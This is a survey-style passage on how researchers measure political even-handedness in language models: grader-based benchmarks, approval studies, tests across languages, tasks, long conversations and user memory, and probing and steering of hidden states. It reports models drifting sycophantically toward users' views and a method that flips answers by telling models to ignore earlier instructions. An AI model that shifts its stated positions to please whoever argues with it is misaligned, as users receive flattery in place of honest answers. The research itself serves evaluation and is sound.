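Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. Llama 4 was close to Sonnet and Grok on this score, though it was far behind on even-handedness. It also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent.

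A model that writes a forceful essay for whichever side the user requests scores well on even-handedness, even though every essay is one-sided. The overall score also doesn't show which side gets worse help when a pair of answers isn't even-handed.

Anthropic repeated the grading on a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs as even when one answer only described the issue as complex, without doing what the user had asked, or when one answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked these pairs as uneven, which fits Anthropic's definition better, since a user who gets a vague reply gets less help than one who gets an essay.

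OpenAI also published a political bias evaluation in October 2025. Stray and colleagues object that the evaluations by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are proprietary and opaque, consider only the American liberal–conservative divide, and don't ask people to judge the answers. The first criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic, which has published its prompts and its instructions to the grader. The other two do apply to its main results, although Anthropic acknowledges the focus on American politics.

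### Perceived slant and approval

Researchers can measure balance by asking readers instead of using a model as judge. In a 2025 study of perceived slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had people compare models' answers to political questions and judge whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. A score of zero means that readers saw no lean overall.

Refusals and hedged answers can seem neutral because they say very little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that a generic centrist answer can also seem neutral while leaving out minority views.

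Stray's definition of neutrality, called maximum equal approval, addresses this by requiring approval to be high as well as equal. Stray and colleagues later defined it mathematically. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer has higher average approval from one side without lower average approval from the other. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest difference between the two sides' average approval.

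To apply this definition, they took 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 issues, ranging from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones. Each prompt had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different models, and GPT-5.4 wrote a balanced answer and one for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table repeats the average approval ratings given earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds those for the default answers. The last column shows which answers would be on the frontier if these averages were the only data.

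| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 | No |
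| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

The two sides approved of Grok's answers as evenly as they did of the balanced ones, but both liked Grok's less. A test that measured only lean would rate the two equally. Stray and colleagues selected the winning answer separately for each issue. The balanced answer won on 60 percent of issues, followed by the default answers of Gemini and GPT with 15 percent each.

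Treating each issue separately also avoids forcing every dispute onto a left–right scale. Participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall.

Approval has its own weaknesses as a measure. Participants rated each answer on seven statements, including whether they approved of it, whether it was fair and whether it included their view. The seven ratings rose and fell together, which suggests that people were mostly rating how much they liked the answer overall. Participants also rated answers written for their own side about as fair as balanced ones, differing by at most 2 percent on average. One side's ratings therefore can't show whether an answer is one-sided, and the measure works only because it compares both sides.

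High approval from both sides doesn't guarantee that an answer is accurate either. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy both sides should discourage false claims, but they tested only issues of values and left factual disputes to future work.

### Why the rankings differ

These measures can rank the same models differently because they reward different behaviour. The table shows how four invented models would probably score on questions about compulsory voting.

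| The model's behaviour | Stance label | Coverage | Even-handedness | Perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss it | "Other" or "neutral" | None | Depends on the grader | None |
| Gives each side one sentence | "Both" | Low | High | Little |
| Argues for whichever side the user requests | "Yes" or "no" | Low | High | Strong in each answer |
| Sets out six views, four of them in favour | "Both" | High | High | Some |

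Something like the last case may explain o4-mini's results. It had the highest coverage on the political questions in OvertonBench, yet it was the second most slanted model in the ranking by Westwood and colleagues. Across seven models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. A correlation this size could easily be due to chance with only seven models, but it suggests that low slant can't be used as a substitute for high coverage.

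Adding another view to an answer can lower its OvertonBench score, because the score comes from readers' ratings. If the extra view makes people feel less well represented, their group's average can drop below 4 and the score falls. Stray and colleagues write instead that adding a view always improves the score, while approval may fall because some readers dislike seeing the other side. The score is only certain not to fall if a view counts as covered whenever it appears in the answer.

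### Models as judges of other models

Most of these measures rely on a model to judge the answers, and developers sometimes use their own models, which could favour themselves or their relatives. The results here don't show a simple bias of this kind. Claude gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores for even-handedness than it gave the Claude models. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score newer models on the political questions, Gemini 3 Pro came last of 11. But Gemini's large error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a judge can score a particular model very inaccurately even if it doesn't favour its own family.

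Agreement between graders is only limited evidence that their grades are right. In Anthropic's check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the even-handedness grades. But the six models' scores in the main test averaged about 90 percent, and two graders that each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that human graders agreed less often than the models did, on 85 percent of pairs in a similar test, but the models could be agreeing more because they make the same mistakes.

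The choice of judge can also change the scores without changing which model scores higher. Fu and colleagues measured the coverage of one trained model with three different classifiers, and the averages were 43, 55 and 72 out of 100. The trained model scored higher than the prompted version with all three. A comparison made with one judge can therefore be informative even when the score itself means little.

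A deeper objection is that the developer also decides what counts as balance. Anthropic trains Claude to follow its idea of even-handedness, writes a test based on that idea and uses Claude as the grader. A high score shows that Claude meets Anthropic's standard, but people with a different standard may not find its answers fair. Replacing the grader with GPT-5 doesn't solve this, because GPT-5 follows the same grading instructions. Anthropic has published those instructions, so critics can rewrite them and see whether the ranking changes.

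## Whether balance carries over to new topics, tasks and users

A model that gives balanced answers on one test may have learned to treat positions fairly, or it may have learned a format for one kind of prompt. To find out which, researchers need to change one feature of the request at a time while keeping the dispute the same. When they test a new topic, the dispute changes too, so they need to keep the form of the request the same instead.

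| What changes | Example | Result that would suggest a surface habit |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | From a dispute in the training data to one outside it | Balanced answers on the trained topics only |
| Wording | From "Should voting be compulsory?" to "Voting should be compulsory, right?" | The answer follows the slant of the question |
| Answer format | From open text to a list of options | Neutral in one format, firmly on one side in the other |
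| Task | From a question to a request for a policy briefing | The briefing argues one side although the user asked for neither |
| Language | From English to Thai | Balanced in English only |
| Length of conversation | From the first reply to the fifth | The model ends up on the user's side, whichever side that is |
| Knowledge of the user | From a stranger to a known party supporter | Supporters of different parties get different slants |

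Some of these results can have innocent explanations. A user who asks for a speech in favour of compulsory voting should get one, and a user who makes a good point in the fourth turn deserves some agreement. It therefore helps to test both sides, for example by having one simulated user argue for a policy and another argue against it. If the model ends up agreeing with both, its position depends on the user rather than the issue.

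### New topics

The neutral-point-of-view training by Hoffmann and colleagues improved neutrality nearly as much on new topics as on the topics used in training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models opinions on some questions and then asked them others to see how far a lean carries over.

They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained three base models on sets of answers in which one group supplied anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10 points, and the other group supplied the rest. Half of the questions appeared in training, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half didn't. Every model went through supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. The measure of a lean was:

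agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

The table shows the average distance of Llama 3.1 8B's scores from an even split (50 percent), in percentage points, across all the mixtures and training routes. A score of 80 percent, for example, is 30 points away. The training data were 27 points from an even split on average.

| Groups compared | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
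|---|---|---|
| Political party | 35.5 | 18.8 |
| Education | 37.3 | 9.2 |
| Religion | 36.1 | 19.7 |

Training exaggerated the imbalance on the questions it covered. On other questions, the imbalance was between a quarter and just over half as strong. A test that uses only trained questions would overstate the training's effect on other questions. The other questions came from the same surveys and had the same multiple-choice format, so the effect on very different topics could be weaker still.

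Liu and colleagues also tested how easily the trained models changed their answers. They call a model neutral if its agreement score is between 40 and 60 percent, so a model that chose the Democratic answer to 50 questions and the Republican answer to 50 others would count as neutral even if none of its answers mentioned a second view.

They pushed each model towards the answers of the group it agreed with less. One method added a sentence to the prompt saying that some source endorsed the opposing answer, and another told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose that answer. A third adjusted the model's internal activity, and a fourth trained it further on opposing answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped in versions of Llama 3.1 8B with two stages of training.

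| Lean after the first and final stage | Endorsement | Instruction to override | Internal adjustment | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, then neutral | 21 | 58 | 30 | 27 |
| Democratic, then Democratic | 2 | 14 | 8 | 26 |
| Republican, then Republican | 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Democratic, then neutral | 1 | 5 | 3 | 39 |
| Republican, then neutral | 4 | 7 | 15 | 28 |

Models that were neutral after both stages changed far more answers than consistently partisan ones under the first three methods, though not under further training. But models that started out partisan and ended up neutral mostly resisted the same methods. How easily a model moves therefore seems to depend more on the first stage than on whether its answers are evenly split at the end of training, perhaps because an evenly mixed set of answers never makes either side's answer much more probable than the other's.

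### Multiple choice and open answers

The models in that experiment could only pick an option. *Whose Side Are You On?* compares formats on the same material, 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. Each model answered five differently worded multiple-choice prompts about each post, choosing to support it, oppose it, stay neutral or say it wasn't sure. The table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Agreement means consistency across the five wordings, first for all answers and then excluding "neutral" and "not sure". All figures are percentages.

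| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned | Agreement among the rest, base | Agreement among the rest, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1 | 22.1 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11.4 | 56.9 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 16.2 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Instruction tuning made Gemma choose "neutral" seven times as often, but its overall agreement across wordings fell by 11 points, so it apparently chose "neutral" under some wordings and not others. When Gemma took a side, it was no more consistent than before, so the change looks superficial. Gemma's pattern isn't general, however, because Llama became more consistent on both measures and Qwen became more consistent when it took sides. The last two columns also compare different sets of answers, because they exclude neutral answers,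 which the tuned models give more often.

The instruction-tuned Gemma also wrote open replies to 2,000 of the posts. When at least four of its five multiple-choice answers agreed, its open reply expressed the same stance only 59.8 percent of the time. Across the nine models in the main comparison, few neutral stances stayed the same in every format, and most of the stable stances were support or opposition. However, two annotators who examined 30 inconsistent cases often found weak or qualified statements rather than direct contradictions.

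Researchers have disagreed for years about what multiple-choice tests can show. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models changed their answers to a popular political quiz when they no longer had to pick an option, when the instruction forcing a choice changed, and when they answered in open text. Small rewordings also changed the answers. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, add that a forced choice hides refusals, because a model that would decline to answer a real user has to pick an option.

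Questionnaire answers may also fail to predict concrete choices. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire. Their answers agreed most with those of politicians on the left. But nine leading models looked centrist when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

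Fixed options still give numbers that are easy to compare, which is why *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses them, but it adds open answers because models may tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) combines the two by taking questions from an established survey, letting models answer in open text, and detecting the stance automatically. Fixed options can also show which side a model would choose if it had to, although a forced choice isn't necessarily a failure of balance.

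### Requests that assume one side

A request can build a position into its wording. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, created 114,745 pairs of such requests from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One pair asks the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops are bad for workers and, separately, why "you believe" that they are a beneficial part of economic development. A judge model rates how far the two answers agree, from −2 to 2, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100:

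consistency = 100 × (average rating + 2) / 4

If the model refuses both requests, the pair gets a rating of 2, and if it refuses only one, the pair gets 0.

The base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open model, scored 7.42, so it nearly always defended whatever belief the prompt gave it. The trained version scored 34.38 without extended reasoning. Refusals account for less than 3 points of that score, so most of the improvement came from answers that depended less on the framing. The trained model's paired answers still disagreed more than they agreed.

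Claude models scored between 55 and 69, while OpenAI's chat models scored between 11 and 27. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but judging by their figures, refusals seem to play a smaller role. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top scorer, refused both requests in 15 percent of pairs and one request in 30 percent. Under the scoring rule, these pairs average 67 points and the rest about 71, so leaving out the pairs with refusals would hardly change its score.

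A high score doesn't prove that the answers are balanced, because a model that defends the same side both times also scores well. A model that writes a strong case for each side scores badly here, although Anthropic's Paired Prompts test would count it as even-handed. The low score is easier to defend when the prompt says "you believe", because a model that professes opposite beliefs to two users misleads at least one of them. Writing an essay for each side on request need not mislead anybody.

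### Writing tasks in Swedish

Most people who use a chatbot for politics don't ask for its views, and many ask it to write something. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested such writing requests before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and letters. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (2025), which drew them from real conversations with chatbots. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, for a total of 148,302 requests across six models.

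The table shows for how many of the 107 proposals at least half of a model's answers to the neutral requests fell into one category. "Only in favour" means the text mentions no opposing argument.

| Model | Neutral or mixed | Only in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
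| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

GPT's balance evidently carried over to many writing tasks, while Grok and DeepSeek usually wrote for one side. But some of the requests labeled "neutral" favored one side. In one of Bruinsma and colleagues' examples, the model has to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that writes a supportive essay is following that instruction, so the last column partly measures how literally each model interprets a request. Such wording may also explain why no model opposed any proposal in most of its answers.

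Grok's stance on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender varied across 77 writing tasks, even though the proposal was the same each time and the temperature was zero. It wrote 12 texts wholly or mostly in favour, 37 wholly or mostly against and 25 neutral ones, and it refused three times. Researchers who used only one task could have concluded that Grok was supportive, opposed or neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues haven't yet analysed which kinds of task produced which stance, and they haven't finished checking their automated labels against human ones.

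When a request did specify a side, all six models usually complied, despite their default balance. They wrote the requested supportive text 83 to 93 percent of the time and the requested critical text 97 to 99 percent of the time.

Models can also lose balance when they pass on someone else's message. *Stance Drift* (2026) had nine models convey users' messages on 112 propositions. The three main kinds of error were taking a side when the message was neutral, making a stance more extreme, and reversing it. Some drift remained under every prompt and sampling setting tested.

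### Other languages

A result in English may not hold in other languages. In *Clash of Languages*, 11 models wrote passages arguing for, arguing against and neutrally describing 14 subjects in 16 languages. The study placed each model's neutral passages on a scale between its own arguments for and against. Language had a large effect on these positions, but the effect depended almost entirely on the subject, so no language had a consistent lean that a developer could remove with a single correction.

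Small changes of wording, such as replacing "regarding" with "on the topic of", also moved the neutral passages, by 0.16 units on this scale, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Word choice in translation could explain the whole language effect only if a new translation moved the passages considerably more than a change of synonym does.

Balance may be a general disposition. In a comparison of 11 models, those whose neutral passages depended less on language also tended to give more equal help with requests for and against a position. The correlation between language dependence and even-handedness was −0.65, but with so few models the confidence interval was wide, from −0.90 to −0.08.

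Studies with fixed questions also find differences between languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), the average stance on 62 statements was −2.49 in Portuguese, clearly different from zero, but −0.03 in Spanish. Barmettler found that models voted inconsistently across Switzerland's four national languages.

### Long conversations

Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model played the user, who was undecided, in favour or opposed, and either asked for the assistant's opinion or argued without asking for it. After five turns, a judge model decided whether the assistant agreed with a claim, disagreed with it, engaged with both sides without endorsing either, or refused.

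The judge labelled every turn in 289 of the conversations. Only 31.5 percent of these kept the same label throughout, and the most common changes were from neutral to agreement and from neutral to disagreement. When users asked for an opinion and had one of their own, assistants took the user's side in 22 percent of first replies and 71 percent of fifth replies. When users argued instead, the share rose from 41 to 78 percent, so a test that stops at the first reply would miss most of these shifts.

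Neutral assistants were easier to win over than committed ones. After an assistant had stayed neutral with an undecided user, the strongest simulated user won it over in 84 percent of conversations and the weakest in 77 percent. After an assistant had taken a side, the strongest user arguing the opposite reversed its position in 71 percent of conversations and the weakest in 59 percent. Liu and colleagues found something similar for evenly split choices, but the neutral replies here engaged with both sides.

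The test is harsh because the simulated users who asked for an opinion eventually insisted on an answer. Its topics also include settled questions, such as the shape of the earth, on which a neutral answer would be a mistake. Individual results are noisy too, since a second run of the same conversation received the same label only 79 percent of the time. Still, the models differ widely enough to show that neutral assistants don't have to give way under pressure. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick sided with both the supporter and the opponent on 95 percent of topics, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 8 percent.

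Material in the conversation can have a similar effect without a persistent user. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 27.2 percent shift in Grok 4's stated political beliefs after it read texts from the opposing side. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off as conversations continued, and that short reminders of the goal reduced it. But it measured drift from users' instructions, so a reminder to stay balanced might not work as well against a user who wants agreement.

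### What the model knows about the user

Because raters like agreement, training could teach a model to adapt its answers to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two of the ways a model can learn about a user by giving it the user's opinion, a label such as a party, both, or neither. With only the label, the model has to infer the opinion from a stereotype before it can agree with it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) extends the idea to researchers, arguing that a model's score on a political test may partly reflect who it infers is asking.

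Most studies use invented users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* has its simulated users reveal their views over seven turns before they ask the test question. It then asks the model to place the user on a political scale, to check whether the model detected those views. Without this check, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' views or that it failed to detect them.

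Real accounts contain much subtler cues. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran with 160 American users in the last days before the November midterms. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

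With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. An answer with memory also differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

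Moving towards the user's party can make an answer more or less balanced. One Republican's answer about the Ohio Senate race went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it, which is more balanced by the judges' ratings. One Democrat's answer about Michigan went from 0 to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The averages show that memory changes the slant, but not whether it makes the typical answer more or less balanced. The results are preliminary, and the comparison may miss some personalisation because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

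### A compact test

A single test could cover all seven features without trying every combination. It might use 50 questions, of which 20 are contested and covered in training, 20 are contested but not covered, and 10 are settled. The baseline would be a plain question in English from an unknown user, and every other version would change one thing.

| Feature | Versions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two neutral rewordings, one slanted in favour and one against | The neutral rewordings show the effect of wording alone |
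| Format | Multiple choice with an option for "both sides have a good case", in two orders | The second order shows whether position in the list matters |
| Task | A neutral briefing, an essay in favour and an essay against | The essays should be equally good, not balanced |
| Language | Two other languages, with two independent translations in each | The second translation separates language from word choice |
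| Conversation | The question after four turns arguing for, against or about something unrelated | The unrelated turns show the effect of length alone |
| User | A memory that the user supports one party, the other party or neither | The third memory mentions only a houseplant |

The houseplant comes from *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which uses it as a placebo to check whether a memory's content matters or only its presence. Including the baseline, each question has 20 versions. Sampling each version ten times would give 10,000 answers per model, whereas crossing every version with every other would require 2.4 million.

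A judge model would record which positions each answer includes and how well it argues for them, and would count refusals separately. Fluent speakers would check a sample in every language. A difference between versions would count only if it clearly exceeded the differences among repeated answers to the same version. The Princeton researchers asked everything twice for the same reason. The settled questions, such as whether the earth is round, would show whether the model has learned to give both sides regardless of the evidence.

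To see what training contributes, researchers could run the same test on the base model with a fixed prompt, on the model after supervised fine-tuning and on the final model. If the prompted base model stayed as balanced as the final one in every version of the test, training would have added little beyond making balance the default. Changing one feature at a time would miss some combined effects, so a few combinations of the features that mattered most on their own would be worth adding, such as a long argument in Thai with a known party supporter.

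## What remains inside the model after training

All the tests so far examine the text a model writes. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt, and compare them before and after alignment training. They can then investigate whether a model that no longer takes sides has lost its information about the sides, or still has it and uses it differently.

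### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. We can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a property such as political party as a direction in that space.

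A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers run texts with known labels through the model, then fit one weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates the labels:

s = h · ω

Here h is the hidden state, ω is the list of weights, and s is the resulting score. A probe with thousands of weights can also fit meaningless labels. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) notes that probes trained on shuffled labels can reach 100 percent accuracy, as can probes for political content, but the shuffled-label probes fall to chance on a category of topics left out of training.

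A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks hidden states into parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of a feature, zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state during generation, so that h becomes h + αd, and look for changes in the text.

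Training can change a model's output without changing the information inside it. In an invented example, a number p in the hidden state represents how right-leaning the text is so far. The log-odds that the model continues with a right-leaning argument rather than a left-leaning one are w × p, where w is the weight that later layers give to p. Training can therefore change these odds by changing w, even if p stays the same.

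| | p | w | Chance of a right-leaning continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| After training that weakens the use of p | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| After training that weakens p itself | 0.067 | 3 | 55% |

Training that reduces p and training that reduces w produce the same text, but a probe would find p nearly gone after the first and unchanged after the second. If training had reduced p, steering it back up to 1 would restore the 95 percent chance, whereas if training had reduced w, p would have to be steered up to 15.

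### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A probe at layer 18 reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

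When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. The probe's AUC of 0.935 corresponds to about 86 percent accuracy if the scores for each party follow bell curves of equal width. Tam partly attributes the gap to tweets with no partisan content, such as holiday greetings, but those tweets make the probe's task harder too. The model's hidden states therefore seem to contain much more information about party than its answers show. However, a probe can learn the habits of individual politicians if their tweets appear in both the training and the test data.

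In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used this direction to compare the base and aligned versions on the 84 prompts described earlier. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| Measure | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

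The scores were much closer together after alignment training. The prompt about the Heritage Foundation had the base model's highest score and accounts for almost 30 percent of the variance in that model's scores. But without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the aligned model's.

Although the aligned model's text was balanced, its average score is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. Tam traces part of this to a feature for formal, structured writing, with numbered points and cited sources, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A larger part, 0.114, is the autoencoder's constant. Tam interprets the constant as the average position of the tweets, which can't be quite right, because that average has to lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of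 0.080. The zero point of the scale therefore has no clear political meaning, and the spread of the scores is more informative than their average.

Tam then identified five of the autoencoder's 32,768 features that seemed to encode political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden and advocacy of progressive laws. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero on all 84 prompts in the aligned model.

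In the final experiment, Tam steered the base and aligned models along single features on 12 prompts. Strengthening the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and strengthening the progressive feature made it call them a "moral imperative". The aligned model gave a neutral description both times, in the first case describing what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from influencing the text.

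### How far the link is cut

The first half of that conclusion is well supported for the aligned model. A probe couldn't separate the parties' tweets so well if training had erased the information. But we don't know how much of this structure came from the base model, because Tam fitted the probe only on the aligned version. A direction that separates the parties in the aligned model might mean something else in the base model, so Tam says the base model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan. The autoencoder has the same limitation, since its features also come from the aligned model.

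The narrower spread of scores fits a weaker partisan representation better than an intact one that later layers no longer use. If training had changed only how later layers use the partisan direction, the scores at layer 18 would have stayed as far apart as before. Since they moved closer together, training also changed the hidden states, at least for these prompts. The prompt format could explain part of the change. A chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens, which could make the final hidden states more alike, and Tam doesn't report whether the aligned model's prompts used one.

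The inactive features are also weaker evidence than they seem. For each hidden state, the autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a zero shows only that a feature was not among the 64 strongest. These features were seldom active in the base model either. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a feature for social justice advocacy was active on six prompts, three of which were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

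Steering shifted both models' partisan scores equally because adding the same vector to any hidden state changes its score by the same amount, whatever the model does next. Tam also takes the equal shift to mean that the aligned model's representation still responds, but the shift would occur either way. The informative result is the difference in the text the models generated, which comes from only 12 prompts.

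Single features were also a weak test of the link. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full partisan direction moved it by 12.00, about eight times as far. In the invented example, a small push would have little effect on a model with a low w, but a large push would still have an effect.

In Tam's earlier experiment on the aligned model, large changes along the full direction, at 15 to 30 percent of the size of the hidden state, did reverse the model's stance on some of the 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" by praising universal coverage when steered left, but when steered right it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, apparently without basis. Steering didn't always have the expected effect. Given "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the model opposed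 the idea when steered left. The link between this direction and the model's stance therefore seems weaker but still present.

The aligned model's resistance to steering in the later experiment could be partly due to the chat format, if only that experiment's prompts used it. In the earlier experiment, the model often continued a stem directly, as a base model would. Even after Tam removed the partisan component, it completed the Supreme Court stem with "a disaster for American democracy" and an invented newspaper byline. In the later experiment, its answers usually restated the subject and then described it, as an assistant's reply does.

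All this evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Tam notes that other developers use different raters and training methods, which may leave different structures in their models.

### Moral and other directions before and after training

Fitting a direction separately in each version avoids the main problem with Tam's comparison. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven pairs of base and aligned models, including Llama 3.1 8B. It covers five kinds of moral concern that psychologists call moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The direction for each concern is the average hidden state for scenarios about that concern minus the average for other scenarios.

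They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five concerns were distinguishable in every base model, so alignment training didn't create the distinctions. But the separation was sometimes weak, with the lowest AUCs just above 0.55. Alignment training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

Yu and colleagues measured how much steering of a given strength changed a model's answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The effect rose from 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 1.42 in the aligned one, and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. In four Qwen models, alignment reduced the effect by a factor of two to four. Alignment training thus made moral directions more influential in Llama, whereas Tam found that partisan features in the same model had lost their influence.

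The two results can both be true because the same model can be balanced in one format and take sides in another. Yu and colleagues measured ratings on a fixed scale, while Tam examined open text. On survey questions, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that three base models were about as inconsistent in the sides they took as the median American voter, or more inconsistent, while their aligned versions were as consistent as strong partisans.

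Some directions change less than others during alignment training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared directions for truthfulness and for refusal in several model families, again including Llama 3.1 8B. The truthfulness direction was very similar in the base and aligned versions, and the direction from either version could be used to steer the other. The refusal direction changed, so that the one from the base model had little effect in the aligned model, although the aligned model's still worked in the base model.

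Nobody has shown whether a partisan direction behaves more like truthfulness or refusal. The same exchange of directions between the base and aligned models would test this directly. If a partisan direction fitted on the base model could steer the aligned one, that would support Tam's claim that the structure existed before alignment training and survived it.

The structure of a base model also seems to affect what alignment training does. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's choices changed on 66 values. If a model followed a value in a share a of the test scenarios before training and a larger share a′ afterwards, the effect was:

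G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

For example, a rise from 60 to 80 percent closes half of the gap to 100 percent, so the effect is 0.5. When the share falls, the change is divided by the starting share instead of the gap. For the best methods, the correlation between these effects and the similarity of the values' directions in the base model was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. If the same is true of balance, a base model's hidden states could help predict which other behaviours will change when a developer trains for it, although a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

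### Judging authorship and negated statements

When a question has no correct answer, it is hard to tell whether a model misuses the information it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore uses questions that have one. The main task was to classify German texts (short chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries) as written by a person or by an AI. The study tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their aligned versions.

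Laubrock measured how well the probes and the models' own answers separated the two classes:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

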